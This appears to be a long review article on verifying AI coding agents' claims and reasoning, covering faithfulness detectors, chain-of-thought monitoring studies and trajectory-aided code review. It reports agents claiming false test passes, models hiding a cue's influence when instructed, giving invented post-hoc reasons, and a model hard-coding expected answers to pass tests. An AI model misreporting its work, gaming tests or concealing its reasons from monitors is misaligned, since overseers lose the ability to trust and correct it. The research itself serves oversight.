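| Recall for unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Yang and colleagues publish only the percentages, but these and the total number of claims determine the counts in the top three rows. Precision is the share of alarms that were right (421 of 463), and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method found (421 of 484). F1 combines the two:

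F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones, so both count equally even though faithful claims are about four times as common. A detector that never flagged a claim as unfaithful would classify 79% of these claims correctly, but its F1 for unfaithful claims would be zero and its macro-F1 only about 44%.

FaithDetector's lead of 12.64 percentage points has a 95% interval of 9.71 to 15.49, so it is unlikely to be chance. The reason for the lead is less clear, because Yang and colleagues didn't separately test the differences between the two methods. FaithDetector had the categories of error and went through the report claim by claim, while the baseline answered one open question and may have mentioned only the most obvious problems. A team might therefore get some of the benefit just by asking a model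 for a verdict on every claim.

In one report, the agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector flagged this mismatch, which the baseline missed.

FaithDetector can also be too strict. In one case, an agent reported that `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The file hadn't existed before, the command succeeded, and it normally creates this file. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. Such alarms do little harm if a reviewer can read the reason and dismiss them.

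The missed claims are a greater concern. About 3% of the claims that FaithDetector didn't flag were unfaithful, and a reviewer who relied on it would probably not check them. The researchers warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, in which case the true figure would be higher. Someone should check the evidence directly for any claim that decides whether to merge or deploy a change.

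### Mistakes, deception and corrections

An unfaithful claim is one that doesn't match the records, whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone. In the database case, nothing suggests that the agent knew its routine discarded the SQL. A careless filter is enough to explain the mistake of the agent that reported "All clean". It had filtered the checker's output down to the lines containing the word "Checked". One of these lines showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, which the agent took to mean that there were no errors.

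Evidence of deception would have to show more than a false claim, for instance that the agent had read the failed test result and then reported a pass. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, since a model can misread or lose track of an observation during a long run. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents more for finishing tasks than for reporting honestly, which could produce overconfident reports without intent to mislead, but they didn't test this.

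Whatever the cause, a correction should keep the part of the claim that the evidence supports. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report state the version it concerns, the conditions the agent tested and what remains unchecked. The payment agent could have written that nine tests in `tests/test_charge.py` pass on the final version, that one of them sends the same request twice in a row, and that it ran no other test files. This would have prompted a reviewer to ask about overlapping requests.

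They also warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, because an agent could then do well by claiming almost nothing. In the tooltip case, an accurate correction would still list the places that got a tooltip and note that the chart button didn't. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide work the agent had done.

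## Judging whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A reviewer can check the claim "all nine tests pass" against the test output. It is harder to check whether concern about database connections really led the agent to reject the lock in round 3, because no tool call returned evidence about that.

A stated reason can conflict with the action that follows, for example if the agent argues against the lock and then adds one. A careful reader can find such a mismatch in the log. A reason can also fit the action without having influenced it. The agent might have chosen the request key regardless of what it wrote about connections. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects what led to the result. Faithful and unfaithful text can look identical in a log, so telling them apart takes an experiment. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) similarly distinguishes the gap between stated and actual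 behaviour from the gap between stated reasoning and actual computation.

### Reasons that don't fit the next action

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, looked for mismatches by hand. They drew 40 random runs from each of three bug-fixing agents, 120 runs with 2,822 steps in total. About ten of each agent's runs had succeeded. They labelled how neighbouring thoughts, actions and results relate, adding labels as they noticed new patterns. A thought about inspecting the uses of a function, followed by a search for that function, counts as aligned. An error message followed by the thought "The bug was fixed" counts as a misinterpretation.

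The table gives the share of thoughts that didn't match the action in the same step.

| Agent | All runs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 3.2% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 3.7% | 0.0% | 4.8% |

In one run, RepairAgent found a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. At step 5 it wrote that all tests had passed, and at step 6 it wrote that the bug was still there. The correct patch was available by then, but the run continued to step 38.

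Mismatches were rare but more common in failed runs. Of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs, 12 contained at least one, compared with one of its ten successful runs. Failed runs averaged 40 steps and successful ones 22, which explains part of the difference. If every step had the same 1.4% chance of a mismatch, about 43% of 40-step runs and 27% of 22-step runs would contain one. With only ten successful runs, chance could account for the rest. Bouzenia and Pradel write that a single mismatch can cause failure, but they acknowledge that they found only an association.

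The agents ignored results more often than they contradicted their own thoughts. In AutoCodeRover's runs, 25.8% of results had little or no effect on the next action. A reader who compares only thoughts with actions will miss these cases.

The rates are also old. RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5, which Bouzenia and Pradel say often makes trivial mistakes. Each agent also ran on a different model, which *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) criticises as a weakness in studies of this kind.

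In a newer study, *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and compared their stated decisions with their moves. When the model had to write its decision on a separate line, the two differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a program instead extracted the decision from free text, the rates for Haiku and Gemini were 26.4% and 22.0%. Most of these mismatches were measurement errors, since a sentence like "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two moves and the program often picked the wrong one. A team that wants software to find mismatches in agent logs should therefore have the agent state its decision in a fixed field.

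The larger problem was that Haiku's decisions did not always follow from its reasoning. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed only 16.7% to break even. It restated the rule, which called for a raise at those numbers, but then chose only to call. It broke its own rule in this way 218 times, choosing the more cautious move in 99.5% of those cases. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a plainer case from a simple grid world, where a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway.

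These rates can't be applied to coding, because poker has a known rule for each decision and most design choices don't. The same check can still be used, so a reader of the payment log can ask whether the agent's premises support the choice of request key, and whether the agent then implemented it.

### Changing the reasoning

The reruns that help to confirm a faulty step can also test faithfulness, if the tester changes only the stated reason. *Project Ariadne* (2026) sets out a procedure for agents. A request q and reasoning steps s₁ to sₙ lead to a result a. The tester replaces step k with a statement s′ₖ that contradicts it, and the agent continues from there:

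a* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, s*ₖ₊₁, …, s*ₙ)

The asterisks mark what the agent produces anew, and the tester compares a* with a.

For the payment fix, the tester could replace the argument in round 3 with "The provider answers within milliseconds, so a lock would hold the connection only briefly" and compare, say, 20 reruns with this sentence and 20 with the original. If the agent chooses the lock much more often with the new sentence, the argument about connections mattered. If the choices stay the same, that argument probably didn't determine the choice, although the agent may also have detected the error in the new sentence and disregarded it.

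A cruder version of this test removes reasoning instead of changing it. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), models wrote code and fixed bugs, then answered again from a shortened copy of their reasoning. Cutting about the later half of the reasoning did not significantly change accuracy, so that part was often unnecessary for a correct answer. But this test measures only correctness, so it would miss a switch between two working designs, such as from a lock to a request key.

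Removing reasoning can also exaggerate how much it matters. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Evidently the odd format affected the decisions as well as the lost content. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning brought decisions closer to those made with the full text, so the content had a modest influence.

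Other experiments insert reasoning that the model never wrote. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), an agent working on simulated household tasks received a plausible but wrong argument for an action. It followed that argument in 81.75% of 400 decisions, and in 28.25% after it was trained to judge actions. So how far an agent's reasoning steers its actions depends on its training, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

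Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, also asked the models about their reasons afterwards. They requested lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that almost always included Einstein. They then inserted into the reasoning text a reason to leave him out, either mild (propagandists have misused his name) or extreme (hatred of humans). After the model gave its list, they asked why Einstein was missing.

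| Model | Expected item in the list, nothing inserted | After a mild reason | After an extreme reason | Model admits the mild reason | Model admits the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, but the later explanations mostly left it out and gave a more respectable reason, such as a wish to cover different fields. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers asked the question after every insertion or only when the item was missing. If they always asked, the last two columns understate how often the models were candid, especially DeepSeek-R1, which still named the item in many lists. Even so, a developer who asks an agent the next day why it rejected the lock shouldn't treat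 the answer as a record of what happened in round 3.

### Planting a cue

In another standard test, the tester adds a cue that should be irrelevant to the prompt and, if the answer changes, checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which the cue was a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the suggestion about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

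*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) includes a coding task in which seven models wrote Python programs using any library they chose. The researchers then repeated each request with a remark against the chosen library, such as a concern about how its project treats contributors or a colleague's preference for another. In another version, they also told the model to act on the remark and hide that it had done so. When the model's behaviour changed, GPT-5 read its reasoning and judged whether the remark had influenced the change.

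| Task | Detected when mentioned in passing | Detected when the model had orders to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a code library | 93% | 94% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% |
| Everyday choices, such as a flight | 16% | 62% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions, with a pattern in the example answers | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | 60% |

The coding result is encouraging, but it covers only eight small tasks. The cues were remarks aimed directly at a library, and a model may treat such remarks as requirements and discuss them openly. GPT-5 was also told which cue to look for, information that a reviewer of a real change usually lacks.

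Instructions that many teams would be willing to give their agents can lower the detection rate. When the prompt told the models to treat non-engineering context as background noise, detection in the coding task fell from 93% to 57%. Telling them to acknowledge such context briefly and then argue on technical grounds lowered it from 74% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 100% to 97% for GLM-4.7. Part of the drop came from reasoning that mentioned the cue and then dismissed it, although the choice had changed. The record should include the agent's instructions, so that a reader who finds purely technical reasons in the log can check whether the agent was told to give them.

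Cues in the prompt affect the choice of algorithm as well as library. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, ran 46,535 experiments on 11 programming tasks with several valid solutions. When the prompt stressed saving memory, none of the programs for walking through a tree used recursion, compared with 89% when it stressed readability. When the prompt called the project a prototype, 70% of the programs for evaluating expressions used `eval`, a risky Python shortcut, compared with 6% when it described a job interview.

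Supposedly meaningless cues, such as team names and colour themes, shifted the choice of algorithm by an average of 26 percentage points. That figure is less reliable because each combination of model, task and cue had only five runs, so a single run with a different algorithm could produce a shift of 20 points. The study also didn't examine the models' reasons. But it shows that a word in the prompt can change a design choice, so a reader should check the whole prompt before accepting "I chose recursion because it is clearer" as the full explanation. Naming the desired algorithm was the most reliable remedy tested.

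*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a case in which a model's reasoning left out what a reviewer would most want to know. Gemma3-4B, a small model, was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It often wrote a table of the expected answers instead of solving the problem, while its reasoning contained only generic remarks about debugging. A reviewer could have found the table by reading the code alone. Changes to the training made the reasoning mention the table more often but didn't necessarily stop the cheating.

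### Full reasoning, a summary or nothing

All these tests need access to the model's reasoning, which many users of commercial models don't have. Duzan and Cooper Stickland received the full reasoning text from Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, Grok 3 Mini and gpt-oss-120b, but Anthropic's interface returned only a summary for the Claude 4.5 models. Only a short summary is readable in Bolin's sample Codex log. Hao and colleagues excluded closed models from their study because they couldn't access the reasoning.

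A summary adds another possible source of error. If a summary doesn't mention a cue, the model may never have written about the cue, or the summary may have left it out. Either could explain the low detection rates for Claude in the everyday choices. But summaries can't explain the whole pattern, because detection also stayed at or below 40% for the models that returned their full text.

It isn't clear how much a reviewer loses by reading a summary of an agent's reasoning instead of the full text. In the coding runs that Wang, Huang and colleagues studied, checkable claims about the task made up only 18.5% of the reasoning text. A good short summary could keep most of these claims, but a vague one could leave out the guess that led to a bug.

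Sometimes the harness loses reasoning that the model supplied. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning in a separate field, and in Wang's poker study fewer than 1% of its ordinary answers contained a free-text conclusion that the program could read. A harness that saves only the answer would store almost nothing about why the model acted. Since access to the reasoning can change with a new model or product version, a team should check one of its own transcripts to see which text it contains.

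Even when the reasoning text is accessible, it may not be informative. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, so good results from older models, including the 93% in the library test, may not apply to it.

### Is reasoning text an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning text isn't an explanation unless someone has verified it. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step must matter, so that changing it could change the result. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning and not on something else. The text must include every critical cause, and its steps must follow proper standards of reasoning.

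Barez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure, which leave the reader with different amounts of usable information. When a model follows a planted answer and invents a derivation for it, the text is misleading. When it miscalculates a triangle's side as 16 and later silently uses the correct 13, the answer is right but the written reasoning is wrong. In the third kind, the text omits a shortcut the model used. For example, researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked, it described carrying digits as taught in school. Barez and colleagues regard such text as incomplete, not false, and as useful if someone validates it.

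Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that cue tests set the wrong standard, because any short text leaves out part of what happened in the model. Failing to mention a cue therefore doesn't prove that the stated steps had no effect on the answer. In their main experiments, with three small models answering multiple-choice questions, the cue test labelled at least 80% of the reasoning texts unfaithful. They then took texts that had failed the test and put three dots in their place. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so in those cases the text had affected the answer. They also found that a cue can influence the answer through reasoning that never mentions it.

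Their other argument is weaker for someone reading a single log. They generated many answers to the same question and calculated the chance that at least one of k reasoning texts mentions the cue:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of answers that followed the cue, c is how many of their texts mention it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model reached almost 90% with 16 texts. A 13% chance of each text mentioning the cue would be enough to produce that result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A reviewer has only one text from one run, and at that rate it would have an 87% chance of leaving the cue out. For cues hidden in formatting or metadata, extra texts barely raised the percentage.

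The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues don't require the text to describe every internal computation, they accept that cue tests can overstate the problem, and they recommend using reasoning text for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning text is faithful. For the argument against the lock, their positions lead to different conclusions on only one point:

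| What a reviewer might infer from round 3 | If reasoning text is useful evidence | If it is no explanation without verification |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote about a lock before it edited the code | Yes, the log shows it | Yes, the log shows it |
| Concern about connections influenced the choice | Plausible, and a good lead to follow | Unknown until someone changes the argument and reruns the agent |
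| Nothing else influenced the choice | No | No |
| A lock really would tie up too many connections | No, someone has to measure it | No, someone has to measure it |

Duzan and Cooper Stickland rewrote some cues for the everyday choices so that the model had to connect a chain of facts before the cue made sense. Detection rose from 12% to 51%, because the model worked through the chain in its reasoning. Stated reasons are therefore more credible when the model had to write out its reasoning to reach the decision, as in a long diagnosis that combines several observations. The result gives less support to the stated reasons for a preference the model could form at once, such as choosing a request key over a lock. The stronger models needed chains of 15 links instead of six before they had to write the connection out.

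For most reviews, the last row of the table matters more than the dispute over the agent's real reason. The reviewer can measure how long the provider takes to respond and decide if the team can accept a lock, whether or not the concern about connections drove the agent's choice.

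## Reviewing a change with the trajectory at hand

Luo and colleagues tested whether leads like the argument against the lock help a reviewer find problems that are hard to see in the diff. They had AI agents review the same code with and without the record of how another agent had written it.

### How the study scored a review

Scoring a review requires a list of the problems a good reviewer should find. Luo and colleagues first looked at public projects that store agent sessions with Entire, but people had left few review comments on those projects. They therefore had a model write the list by comparing a first version of a change with a better one and describing the differences as review comments on the first version.

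They tested this procedure on 100 pull requests from 49 popular projects. Each pull request had two commits, with human review comments made between them. GPT-5.5 was given the request and both versions but not the comments. In a pull request to Alamofire, a Swift networking library, the first version could try to import Apple's Combine framework on Linux and Windows, where it may not exist. The second version excluded both systems. From this difference, the model wrote a comment warning of a failed build, a concern that a human reviewer had also raised. Over three rounds, the model's comments covered an average of 81.2% of the 126 human comments, and every comment it wrote matched a human one.

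The main dataset uses DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks from 91 repositories. Each task has a reference solution that the agents can't see. Three agents attempted every task: GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in GitHub Copilot CLI. This produced 339 implementations with their trajectories. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each implementation with the task description and the reference solution. It wrote 882 reference comments: 355 on GPT-5.5's code, 185 on GPT-5.6 Sol's and 342 on Gemini's.

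GPT-5.6 Sol was also the reviewer, and it reviewed all three sets of code in the review modes of both Codex CLI and Copilot CLI, for six configurations in total. For each configuration, Luo and colleagues calculated recall, which here means the share of reference comments that the review matched.

Two comments match if fixing the problem in one would fully or largely resolve the problem in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol also made this judgement.

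### Full access and four alternatives

Averaged over the six configurations, the reviewers found 23.03% of the reference comments with only the diff and the repository, and 25.87% when they could also read the full trajectory. Recall rose in four configurations and fell by one or two comments out of 185 in the two where GPT-5.6 Sol had written the code. The overall gain may have been small because the reviewers retrieved only about 10% of the trajectory's text.

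Luo and colleagues then tried four other ways of using it:

- **Messages.** The reviewer gets the user's request and all the agent's messages in order, without tool calls or their output. It checks this account against the patch and the repository.
- **Self-selected signals.** The reviewer gets the full trajectory. Before it looks at the code, it extracts the requirements and picks out whatever evidence it considers useful, in any format.
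- **Evidence-linked map.** Before it looks at the code, the reviewer extracts the requirements and writes a list of questions. Each priority question cites the step that prompted it and names a place in the code, a possible counterexample and a check. The reviewer then investigates the questions with up to ten targeted checks, without changing the list. A separate pass over the code looks for problems that the list missed.
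- **Code-first scrutiny.** The reviewer forms an opinion from the patch and the repository, then searches the trajectory for assumptions and test results that challenge it. It may report only problems in the code, not complaints about the agent's plan.

The table gives the recall of each method in per cent.

| Code written by | Reviewed in | Diff only | Full trajectory | Messages | Self-selected signals | Evidence-linked map | Code-first scrutiny |
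|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 27.9 | 31.5 | 36.1 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.2 | 15.1 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Codex CLI | 26.9 | 28.9 | 30.4 | 29.2 | 36.3 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Copilot CLI | 26.8 | 33.5 | 37.5 | 34.1 | 38.3 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Copilot CLI | 16.8 | 16.2 | 21.6 | 17.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Copilot CLI | 23.7 | 29.8 | 31.9 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 29.5 |
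| Mean | | 23.0 | 25.9 | 29.0 | 27.8 | 30.4 | 27.1 |

Messages performs almost as well as the map, although it leaves out every test result and every file the agent read. It may work well because the plans and assumptions no longer sit between long stretches of tool output, but the study didn't test this explanation.

Luo and colleagues repeated one configuration, GPT-5.5's code in Copilot CLI, three times. Diff-only review averaged 27.1%, Messages and the map both averaged 36.7%, and no method varied by more than three points between runs. The advantage is less certain for GPT-5.6 Sol's code, where the map found only five more reference comments than diff-only review in Codex CLI and three more in Copilot CLI. Differences that small could easily be chance.

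A reviewer cares most about problems that make the change fail. GPT-6 Astra identified 51 reference comments that directly explained why an implementation had failed DeepSWE's tests. The next table gives recall for these comments, along with the time and estimated price of a review. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest median among the six configurations.

| Method | Recall on failure-linked comments | Minutes per review | Cost per review |
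|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 22.9% | 1.85–2.42 | $0.36–0.56 |
| Messages | 30.8% | 1.88–2.90 | $0.45–0.60 |
| Self-selected signals | 31.7% | 2.23–3.38 | $0.60–0.91 |
| Evidence-linked map | 40.4% | 3.22–7.12 | $1.13–2.06 |
| Code-first scrutiny | 32.5% | 2.57–4.05 | $0.71–1.06 |

The map's lead over diff-only review is much larger here, at 17.5 percentage points, than for the other comments, where it is 6.9 points. But the 51 comments average only 17 per coding agent, so finding or missing one can change a configuration's recall by about six points, which makes the size of the lead less reliable than its direction.

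Review with Messages costs little more than diff-only review, and for GPT-5.5's code in Codex CLI it cost slightly less ($0.54 against $0.56). Review with the map needs about three to six times as many input tokens as diff-only review. An extra dollar or so is little to pay for checking a payment system, but it adds up for a team that reviews hundreds of routine changes a day.

### From a stated assumption to a test

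The cattrs agent's mistaken claim about registered conversion hooks gave the reviewer a question to test: does the new path call them?

An ordinary test can't answer it. If the input is the text "1" and the field holds a whole number, a path that calls a normal hook and a path that ignores it may both return 1. The reviewer therefore needed a hook whose effect would be obvious, like the one that always returns 999. In simplified form, the check looks like this:

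```python
from attrs import define
from cattrs import Converter

@define
class Box:
    width: int

converter = Converter()
converter.register_structure_hook(Box, lambda data, _: Box(999))

existing = converter.structure({"width": "1"}, Box)
new = converter.partial_structure({"width": "1"}, Box).value

assert existing == Box(999)   # passes: the old path calls the hook
assert new == existing        # fails: the new path returns Box(1)
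```

The first assertion confirms that the hook works at all. Without it, a mistake in registering the hook could look like a bug in the new path. The second assertion exposes the bug.

A failure the agent repaired can be as good a lead for a reviewer as an assumption it stated. In another DeepSWE task, an agent extended FastAPI, a Python web framework that groups a service's addresses into routers, which can contain other routers. The agent had to add a setting that makes the service answer OPTIONS requests automatically. Each router can turn the setting on or off, or leave it unspecified, in which case an outer router's value should apply.

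During development, a test of which setting takes precedence had failed. The agent repaired the code, and all 11 tests in its targeted suite passed. The reviewer's map marked the earlier failure as a sign that precedence was hard to get right and listed the question of whether it still worked when routers were nested or reused. The reviewer left the setting unspecified on two inner levels and switched it on at the outermost one. The service should have answered the request but returned error 405, "Method Not Allowed", because the code stored "unspecified" as "off" when it copied a route into the middle router, and this value overrode the outer router's setting.

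For the payment fix, a question in the same format could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Round 3: the agent rejects a lock that would make a retry wait; its new test sends two requests in a row |
| Question | What happens if the retry arrives before the first request has finished? |
| Place in the code | The key lookup in `charge` |
| Counterexample | Two overlapping requests with the same key |
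| Check | Use a slow simulated provider and count the charges |

The overlapping-request test from the decision pin performs this check.

### What diff-only review still finds

A reviewer with the map missed some problems that a diff-only reviewer found. In Codex CLI, the two methods found the following among the 355 reference comments on GPT-5.5's code:

| Found by | Comments |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 71 |
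| The map only | 58 |
| Diff-only review only | 28 |
| Neither | 198 |

The map found 129 comments (36.3%), and diff-only review found 99 (27.9%). Both methods found 71 of the same comments, the map alone found another 58, and diff-only review alone found another 28, for a total of 157 (44.2%). In all six configurations, diff-only review found at least one comment that the map missed.

Running both reviews therefore finds more problems than running either alone, but part of the gain may come from reviewing twice. A model doesn't find the same problems every time, so two diff-only reviews would also find more than a single one would. Luo and colleagues report the recall of repeated runs but not how much their comments overlapped, so it isn't clear how much of the 44.2% depends on using two different methods. Both reviews also missed more than half of the reference comments.

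### How much of the gain comes from the trajectory

The comparison has a serious gap because the diff-only reviewers never saw the task description, which begins every trajectory. GPT-5.6 Sol used that description to write the reference comments, so some of them may concern requirements that a diff-only reviewer had no way of knowing. This is especially likely for the failure-linked comments, since the benchmark's tests check whether the code meets the requirements. The study could have separated the effect of the description from that of the rest of the trajectory by adding a group of reviewers given only the diff and the description.

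Luo and colleagues don't address this gap directly, but they analysed 4,928 questions from the maps and found that 98.7% cite at least one event other than the request. The reviewers evidently used the rest of the record, but that doesn't prove they needed it to find the problems.

Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, shows how much a missing requirement can matter when reviewing design documents. Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 documents and had a model review each document with and without the conversation in which a developer and an agent had agreed on the design. For one document, the developer had asked for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design specified five minutes. The table counts three reviews per document.

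| Planted defect | Found with the document alone | Found with the conversation as well |
|---|---|---|
| The document contradicts an agreement | 1 of 423 | 416 of 423 |
| The document omits an agreed decision | 264 of 423 (62.4%) | 401 of 423 (94.8%) |
| The defect is visible in the document | 374 of 423 (88.4%) | 370 of 423 (87.5%) |

The result in the first row was almost guaranteed, because Farrag discarded any contradiction that a reviewer could spot without the conversation. The conversations were also scripted and stated each agreement clearly, which real sessions often don't. Still, the pattern suggests that a record helps reviewers most when they check the work against what people agreed, and helps little with problems already visible in the work. A reviewer who has the original request may therefore gain less from the trajectory than Luo and colleagues' averages suggest.

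The evidence-linked map also makes the reviewer think of counterexamples, run targeted checks and go over the code separately, and it uses far more computation. A diff-only reviewer could do all of this without the trajectory, but no diff-only group followed the same procedure, so the map's 7.3-point lead reflects both the record and the more thorough review. Messages gives a cleaner estimate of the record's value because it adds little besides the text, although that text still includes the request.

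The synthetic reference comments are another weakness. In the human pull requests, the second commit often responded to the reviewers, which helps explain why a model could infer their comments from it. A DeepSWE reference solution doesn't respond to the agent's code, so a difference between the two may only reflect another valid design. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some reference comments may be wrong, duplicated or missing. They argue that DeepSWE is widely used and that their test on human comments supports the procedure, but that test covers the easier case. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the reference comments, carried out the reviews and decided which comments matched, so its blind spots could affect all three. This matters more for the absolute recall figures than for the comparison between methods, since every method used the same model.

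### Counting false alarms

Recall doesn't account for false alarms, where a reviewer raises problems that don't exist. Luo and colleagues chose not to measure these because a comment that matches no reference may still be valid. That is a fair reason not to count every unmatched comment as wrong, but we still don't know how much of a developer's time the extra reviews would waste.

In total across the six configurations, diff-only reviewers made 1,945 comments, reviewers with the map 1,994 and reviewers with Messages 1,890, so the higher recall didn't come just from writing more comments. But even in the configuration with the highest recall, 392 comments covered only 136 reference comments, and nobody has checked how many of the others were wrong. False alarms are common in practice. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that developers accepted 36.2% of the functional defects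 reported by CodeRabbit, an AI review tool, and puts false positives at 35.8%.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, did measure wrong rejections. Six models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, decided whether to accept patches written by GPT-5.4. The official tests showed which patches were defective. Most of the defective patches left out something the task required, which is hard to notice in a diff. When shown only the patch, Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine patches in one set with such omissions. Adding the full trajectory didn't give any of the six models its best balance between catching defects and accepting good patches.

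The researchers then replaced the raw trajectory with organised but unverified notes on the changes, the requirements and possible gaps. On 122 runs set aside for testing, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective patches with these notes but also rejected 62% of the good ones. It made no mistakes when it received the results of the official tests, but that isn't a realistic target because the same tests had determined which patches counted as defective.

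Ordinary projects have no official answer, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write a new test for each patch. They kept a test only if it failed on the old code because the required behaviour was missing. If the test passed after the patch, accepting the patch was right only 30% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence that a patch is complete. If the test still failed, rejecting the patch was right 82% of the time. A failure is therefore a good reason to investigate, though the test itself may be wrong, because some of the generated tests demanded more than the task required.

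These models are weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, and they had to give a verdict instead of writing comments. The results still suggest a risk in using the evidence-linked map, because a list of plausible questions can make a reviewer suspicious of good code. The reviewer therefore has to carry out the checks before reporting a problem.

### When engineers read reasoning text

AI agents already do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. Of those with a recorded review, 58.8% had only agents as reviewers and 10.1% had only people, though people may also look at a pull request without leaving a comment. Luo and colleagues' use of AI reviewers is therefore realistic, but a person won't read a long log the way an AI reviewer does.

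*Useful but Unwieldy* (Catalan, Dizon and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 36 people on when and why they read the reasoning text that coding agents display. Of these, 26 worked at a large technology company and ten were software engineering students. Each participant also read one sample exchange with Cline, a coding agent, in its planning mode, and reported how much of the reasoning they understood and what made it difficult. There were 15 such exchanges in four programming languages, so that participants could read code in a language they knew. Four participants later clarified their answers in 15-minute interviews.

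The participants who described their habits read the text mainly when something had gone wrong. One engineer with more than ten years of experience found it important when the result contained errors and a nuisance otherwise. Another scanned it after an agent returned nothing else.

They gave several reasons for skipping it:

- It was too long. One participant wrote, "I get too lazy to read everything".
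- It used technical terms they didn't know, or reasoned differently from how someone in their job would.
- It went in circles or repeated the same point in other words.
- It read as if the agent were talking to itself and not to them.
- They cared only about the answer, or preferred to judge it by their own reasoning.

Catalan and colleagues call the text "indispensable" in their summary, but they also conclude that it isn't worth the effort by default. Both can be true if people rarely need the text but need it badly when they do. The paper doesn't report how many participants gave each reason or how often they read the text, so readers can't tell how common either view is. The researchers argue that their findings also apply when an agent is changing code, but the participants saw only planning exchanges, and none of them reviewed a finished change.

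Reading the log only after an error works for debugging but not for review. The payment agent reports success, nine tests pass and the diff looks sensible, so nothing would prompt these engineers to open the log. In the cattrs case, the value 1 also looked like a correct conversion. A reviewer needs a reason to look other than a visible failure, such as a risky change or an ambiguous request. Some developers already work this way. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents. Most looked at the run after it had finished, while others followed intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky. The interviewees also doubted the agents' own summaries and preferred to see actions and their results.

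### People with agent logs

No published controlled study appears to have had people review the same code change with and without the agent's log. The closest experiments gave every participant the log and varied how it was presented. Yan and colleagues compared VibeTrace, their graphical display of an agent's steps, with conventional logs and report that it helped people understand runs and diagnose errors more accurately and quickly. *AgentStepper* (2026) compares a debugger for agents with console output and log files, using two groups totalling twelve participants. Like the survey on TraceView, these studies examine how to present a log and do not address whether a reviewer should open one.

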